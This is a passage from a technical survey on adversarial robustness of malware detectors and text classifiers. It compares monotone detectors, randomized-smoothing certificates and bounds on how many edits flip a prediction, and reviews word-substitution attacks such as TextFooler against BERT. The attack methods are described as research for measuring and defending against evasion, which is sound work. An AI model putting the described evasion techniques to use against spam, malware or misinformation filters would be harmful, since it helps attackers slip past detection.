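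In the 2026 study, Herzog and colleagues let attackers add up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps. None of the five types of attack evaded a monotone detector. The strongest attack evaded one ordinary baseline detector 64.4% of the time and each of the others at least 95.7% of the time.

The table compares ordinary and monotone detectors before any attack. AUC measures how well a detector ranks malware above harmless programs, and random guessing scores 50%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of alarms that are correct.

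| Study and type of detector | Measure | Ordinary | Monotone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incer and colleagues, decision trees | Detection at about 1% false alarms | 74.6% | 61.9% |
| Gimenez and colleagues, decision trees, 40 features | AUC | 92.3% | 76.2% |
| Gimenez and colleagues, neural network, 40 features | AUC | 89.9% | 69.0% |
| Herzog and colleagues, linear detector | F1 | 30.5% | 23.6% |
| Herzog and colleagues, neural network | F1 | 37.5% | 13.1% |
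| Herzog and colleagues, MalSets | F1 | 48.1% | 38.4% |

A monotone detector loses accuracy because it can't treat any feature as evidence that an app is harmless. If a harmless app has every feature of a malicious one, the detector can't flag the malicious app without flagging the harmless one too. Herzog and colleagues found that this affects 32% of malware when the detector uses 10,000 features, but only 3% when it uses all of them.

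The paper's own detector, MalSets, can use every feature, including those that first appear after training. In the test period, 85% of the distinct features had not occurred in the training year. MalSets converts the text of each feature into a list of numbers and keeps the largest number in each position across all the features of an app. It then adds up these maxima with nonnegative weights to get a score. Adding a feature to an app can't lower any maximum, so it can't lower the score. Because the number of possible features, n, isn't fixed for such a detector, a bound based on √n isn't well defined.

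### Certificates for small changes to a file

Some detectors read the bytes of a file directly. Researchers have developed certificates for these detectors, which are proofs that no permitted change to a given file alters the detector's output. These certificates permit any kind of edit, but only a limited number of edits.

*RS-Del* (2023) describes a detector that makes many copies of a file, deletes bytes from each at random, classifies the copies and takes a vote. Suppose it deletes each byte with probability p and an attacker replaces r bytes. With probability p^r, a copy loses all the replaced bytes and is the same as it would have been without the attack. So the attacker can't reverse a unanimous vote if p^r is greater than one half. For 128 replaced bytes, p has to be about 99.5%, so the classifier must recognise malware from about one byte in 200.

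*Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) reports a certified accuracy of 91% for the deletion method at 128 edits, meaning that for 91% of files, the detector is provably correct after any combination of up to 128 insertions, deletions and replacements. If a file consisted of a million independent, uniformly random bytes and the error rate were 1%, the isoperimetric bound would allow an accuracy of about 98% after 128 replacements. The certificate is therefore consistent with the bound, and concentration would not be the limiting factor.

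Other certificates depend on where the changes occur. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) lists DRSM, a 2023 detector that classifies separate windows of a file and certifies the result against changes to one continuous run of bytes. A short run overlaps only a few windows, so changing it can alter only those windows' votes. The paper also lists CertRob, a 2024 detector for malicious PDFs that applies random noise to features instead of bytes.

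Gimenez and colleagues object that small-change certificates are a poor fit for malware. An altered photograph has to look the same to a person, but nobody looks at the bytes of a program, and a larger file may work just as well. The 2024 paper likewise notes that many attackers can change more than 128 bytes. Monotone detectors can handle additions of any size, but they give no guarantee against an attacker who removes or disguises the features that led to detection. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that such changes are feasible but exclude them from their tests.

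## Applying the bound to text classifiers

A classifier that reads words in order receives a string of n symbols from a large vocabulary. Each replaced word then adds one to the Hamming distance, whether the new word is a synonym of the old one or unrelated to it. For large language models (LLMs), the symbols are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) counts changed tokens in this way, but only in the part of the input that an attacker can alter.

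If the words were independent, McDiarmid's bound of 1.52√n changes at 1% error would hold for a vocabulary of any size.

| Words in the text | Upper bound on the average number of changes | Share of the text |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 | 34% |
| 500 | 34 | 7% |
| 10,000 | 152 | 1.5% |

This limit hardly restricts changes to short texts, because someone who can choose any seven words to replace in a 20-word film review can turn it into a different review.

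The bound also depends on what counts as a position. If each character is a position, a 500-word text has roughly 3,000 positions and the bound is 83 changes, enough to misspell 83 words or completely rewrite about 16 five-letter words.

### Why real text doesn't fit the assumptions

Words depend strongly on their neighbours. If context narrows each word to 1,000 roughly equally likely choices out of 50,000, only about one in 10^34 of 20-word strings is plausible English. A classifier's errors on real text all lie in this tiny set, so the bound for independent words gives no information about how far other real texts are from those errors.

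A text's topic affects words throughout the text, much as the class affects every bit in the two-class mixture. Articles about football and about bond markets differ nearly everywhere, so a topic classifier could in principle withstand changes to a fixed share of the words. Sentiment can be much more fragile. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) point out in *CERT-ED* that it may rest on a single adjective, while fake-news detection typically relies on features spread across the text. If changing one word changes the true label, a classifier that keeps its original label is wrong about the new text, so the distance to a mistake is 1.

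Etesami and colleagues state that their attacks don't rule out robust classifiers for particular distributions, such as images or voice. Their theorem for dependent symbols seems suited to text, because a language model generates one token at a time. An adversary who can override the model's output at chosen points and knows the exact probabilities can steer a 500-token text into an error region of probability 1% with at most 68 interventions on average. But the model generates a new continuation after each intervention, so the final text may share few words with the one it would otherwise have generated. An adversary who doesn't mind that can instead generate about 100 texts and keep one that the classifier gets wrong.

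### Attacks that replace words

The best-known measurements come from Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*. Their attack, TextFooler, focuses on replacing the words that most influence the classifier, and accepts only replacements that pass automatic checks for similar meaning and the same part of speech. It uses the classifier's labels and confidence scores but has no access to its internal workings. They tested it on 1,000 texts from each of five datasets. One target was BERT, a pretrained language model they adapted to each task.

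The last two columns of the table are calculated from their figures. The number of changed words is the average length times the share of words changed, and the bound uses each dataset's length and BERT's error rate before the attack.

| Task | Average words | Accuracy before and after | Share of words changed | Words changed | Bound for independent words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, one sentence (MR) | 20 | 86.0% → 11.5% | 16.7% | 3 | 4 |
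| News topics (AG) | 43 | 94.2% → 12.5% | 22.0% | 9 | 8 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 152 | 97.0% → 6.6% | 13.9% | 21 | 16 |
| Film reviews, full length (IMDB) | 215 | 90.9% → 13.6% | 6.1% | 13 | 16 |
| Fake news | 885 | 97.8% → 19.3% | 11.7% | 104 | 41 |

In three of the five tasks, the number of words the attack changed was above the bound. This doesn't contradict McDiarmid's inequality, because the words aren't independent and the attack doesn't search for the smallest change. The attack also tries only near-synonyms, while the bound allows any replacement. For the same reasons, the results below the bound in the other two tasks are weak evidence that it holds for text.

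The attack's success depends heavily on which words it changes. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words at random positions, still looking for the most damaging replacements, BERT's accuracy on the short film reviews fell only to 68.3%, compared with 11.5% for chosen positions. The search also takes far fewer queries, averaging between 166 and 4,403 per text, against the roughly 2 × 10^10 estimated for MUCIO on 10,000 bits. Much of the difference comes from confidence scores, which let the attacker see whether a change is helping before the label flips.

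The fake-news average combines results from both directions of attack. It was easy to make the classifier label real articles as fake, but much harder to make it label fake articles as real, which is what a publisher of fake news needs.

### Whether the altered texts kept their meaning

These success rates are valid only if the changes preserved the true label. Jin and colleagues asked two native speakers to classify a mixture of original and altered film-review sentences, and the labels they gave the two versions agreed in 92% of cases. The speakers also rated the similarity of the pairs at an average of 0.91 out of 1.

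Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, objected that people may call two sentences similar just because they share most of their words. They instead asked people to rate whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, below the 4 that Morris and colleagues required. For half of the texts, a grammar checker found more errors in the altered version than in the original. In one altered review, "riveting" had become "baffling", and a classifier that changes its answer from positive to negative after that edit is probably right.

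They then tightened the checks until human judges agreed, on average, that the meaning had survived. (For Yelp, the score was just short of 4.)

| Task | Success rate with the original checks | Success rate with stricter checks |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% |

The check on individual word replacements mattered most in the drop. Without it, success rates on the three tasks rose again to between 53% and 87%. A weak search doesn't seem to be the main reason. On MR, a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and selects candidate texts, used over 160 times as many queries but raised the success rate under the strict checks only from 10.6% to 12.0%.

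The two sets of human judgements are compatible, because a review can lose much of its meaning and still be clearly negative. The corrupted-instance definition requires only that the label be preserved, so with 92% agreement most of TextFooler's successes would still count. However, *Elephant in the Room* (2020) found in a human evaluation that the attacks it tested preserved sentiment less as they became more successful, in effect "cheating" by reversing the opinion. A spammer needs to preserve more than the label, since the message also has to persuade its reader.

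More recent attacks use language models to write the changes. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) reports altered texts that read naturally, stay similar in meaning to the originals and mislead LLM classifiers, including models not used to create them. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) reports much less success against a spam filter built on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Mild substitutions, changes in spacing and a short harmless phrase mostly left the spam probability high. The paper attributes this partly to its limited set of changes and doesn't conclude that such filters are robust in general.

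### Greedy search on categorical inputs

Other theoretical work covers classifiers whose inputs are categories, such as words or the fields of a form. Bao, Han and colleagues note in *Towards Understanding the Robustness Against Evasion Attack on Categorical Data* that certifying such a classifier is NP-hard in general. But they show that a greedy search, which makes the best single change at each step, is enough if the classifier satisfies a mild smoothness condition.

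Weak submodularity, a relaxed form of diminishing returns, explains when greedy search succeeds. *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) uses it to characterise which classifiers can be attacked efficiently, and *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs* (2022) builds an attack on the same idea. Define the effect of changing a set of features as the largest increase in the attacker's score that those changes can produce. If the combined effect of several further changes is never more than 1/γ times the sum of their separate effects, greedy selection achieves at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best increase possible with the same number of changes, which is 63% for γ = 1. This guarantee does not apply to a parity rule when its label depends on features in combination and no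 single change gives a useful signal.

Unlike MUCIO, this theory needs structure in the classifier but not independent features. For text, the categorical approach is more promising for measuring one classifier's robustness, though it gives no limit that applies to all classifiers. *Attack-free Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Robustness on Categorical Data* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2024) assesses robustness without running an attack, using measures that include the classifier's sensitivity to each feature.

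### Insertions and deletions

A single insertion can make the Hamming distance between two texts large. Adding one word at the start of an email moves every later word by one position, so the two versions may differ at almost every position. Edit distance avoids this problem by counting the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other.

For two texts of equal length, the edit distance is at most the Hamming distance, because each substitution is an edit. So any upper limit on the number of substitutions needed to reach a mistake is also an upper limit on the number of edits needed. A defender's guarantee against substitutions doesn't carry over to other edits. Huang and colleagues point out that inserting a single word voids a certificate that covers only substitutions.

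With a vocabulary of 50,265 tokens, a 228-word email has about 11 million variants with one substitution and about as many with one insertion. A certificate for one arbitrary edit therefore covers about twice as many texts as a certificate for one substitution.

### How masking produces a certificate

Certificates for text classifiers, like those for malware detectors, often come from randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over many randomly altered copies of the input. *SAFER* (2020) replaces words at random with similar ones and certifies the result against synonym substitutions. This requires the defender to know which synonyms the attacker might use.

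Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, removed that requirement with a method called RanMASK, which hides most of the words in each copy. They adapted it from a method for images by Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*. Suppose each copy keeps k of a text's h words and an attacker replaces d words. The probability that a copy shows at least one replaced word is

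Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k)/C(h, k)

The attack leaves all other copies unchanged. If a share p of the copies receive a given label, the attack can reduce that share by at most Δ, so the label keeps its majority whenever p − Δ is above one half.

For a 40-word text with four words visible in each copy, five replacements give Δ = 42.7% and six give 49.3%. If 95% of the copies agree, the certificate covers five replacements. In practice, the defender estimates p from a few thousand copies and uses the estimate's lower confidence limit.

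Zeng and colleagues certified more than half of the texts in a news-topic dataset against any five replacements, and more than half of a set of film-review sentences against any two. But they subtract βΔ instead of Δ, where β is the share of votes for the label, before the replacement, among copies that show a replaced position. They estimate β by averaging over random positions and then approximate it by p, but an attacker doesn't choose positions at random. In the 40-word example with p = 70%, this shortcut certifies three replacements, because 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.277 is just above one half. If the attacker picks three words whose presence always produced a correct vote, the share can fall to 42.3%. Levine and Feizi set β to 1, which is safe but certifies only two replacements in this example.

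Huang and colleagues delete words instead of masking them, as *RS-Del* does with the bytes of a program. If each copy loses each word with probability q, r edits can cost the top label at most 1 − q^r of the vote and give the runner-up at most the same amount. The certificate therefore covers

r = log_q(1 − (gap between the top two labels)/2)

edits, rounded down. With 90% deletion and a vote of 95% to 5%, it covers five edits of any kind. If the attacker can only insert words, the same vote covers 21 insertions. A monotone filter would withstand any number of them.

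The next table shows the best settings Huang and colleagues report for their method, with RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, as the underlying classifier. The last column is again calculated from the average length and the error rate.

| Texts | Average words | Words deleted | Accuracy | Median certified edits | Bound for independent words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 38 | 80% | 93.3% | 2 | 7 |
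| Film reviews | 231 | 90% | 88.3% | 2 | 16 |
| Spam emails | 228 | 90% | 97.8% | 6 | 21 |
| Unreliable news | 270 | 90% | 98.3% | 6 | 23 |
| Satirical news | 385 | 95% | 92.1% | 8 | 22 |

The certificates are lower limits on the edits needed to change the prediction, so the true distances could lie anywhere in a wide gap. Part of this gap comes from the method, because even a unanimous vote can't certify more than six edits at 90% deletion or 13 at 95%, whatever the length of the text. The medians for spam and unreliable news equal this maximum. Certifying 152 edits in a 10,000-word document would require a classifier that works from about 46 randomly chosen words.

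Newer methods haven't obviously closed the gap. *Text-CRS* (2023) covers some insertions and deletions as well as substitutions, but Huang and colleagues calculate that it doesn't guarantee the classification of texts longer than two words against even one arbitrary edit. *CluCERT* (2025) extends smoothing to LLM classifiers by masking words and substituting similar ones, and *S-GBT* (2026) also concerns word substitutions.

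### Do text classifiers inherit the limit?

No theorem extends the √n limit to real text, and the measurements suggest that other factors currently matter more. The film reviews and spam emails have almost the same average length and the same deletion rate, yet the median certificate is two edits for the reviews and six for the emails. The bounds of 16 and 21 differ proportionally much less. Huang and colleagues attribute the weak results on reviews to the importance of single words such as "not".

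Robustness also depends on the classifier. An undefended RoBERTa spam filter with 2.4% error fell to 36.2% accuracy under TextFooler, while the version that votes over shortened copies, with 2.8% error, kept 95.5% accuracy. The bound is about 20 changes for both. The comparison somewhat overstates the second filter's advantage, because classifying 100 copies per query makes it slow, and Huang and colleagues counted any attack still running after ten minutes as a failure. Still, the shared bound is unlikely to explain such a large difference on the same emails.

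To find out whether text has its own limit, researchers would have to measure how the distance to a mistake grows with length while the task and error rate stay fixed. The five TextFooler datasets can't show this because each length comes with a different task or style of writing. Researchers could cut the same documents to 100, 400 and 1,600 words and train several kinds of classifier to the same error rate at each length. Strong attacks would give upper estimates of the distance, certificates would give lower ones, and people would have to label the altered texts again. A shared test framework such as BODEGA, which *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) uses for misinformation classifiers, would help keep the attacks comparable.

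As text length increases from 100 to 1,600 words, a √n limit allows the distance to grow fourfold, while the distance for a classifier that tolerates a fixed share of changed words would grow sixteenfold. The most robust classifier at each length is the most informative, since a weak classifier can stay far below any limit. Certified distances that grew faster than √n over a wide range of lengths would be good evidence against such a limit for the task. Fourfold growth would be harder to interpret, because better training might still lead to faster growth.
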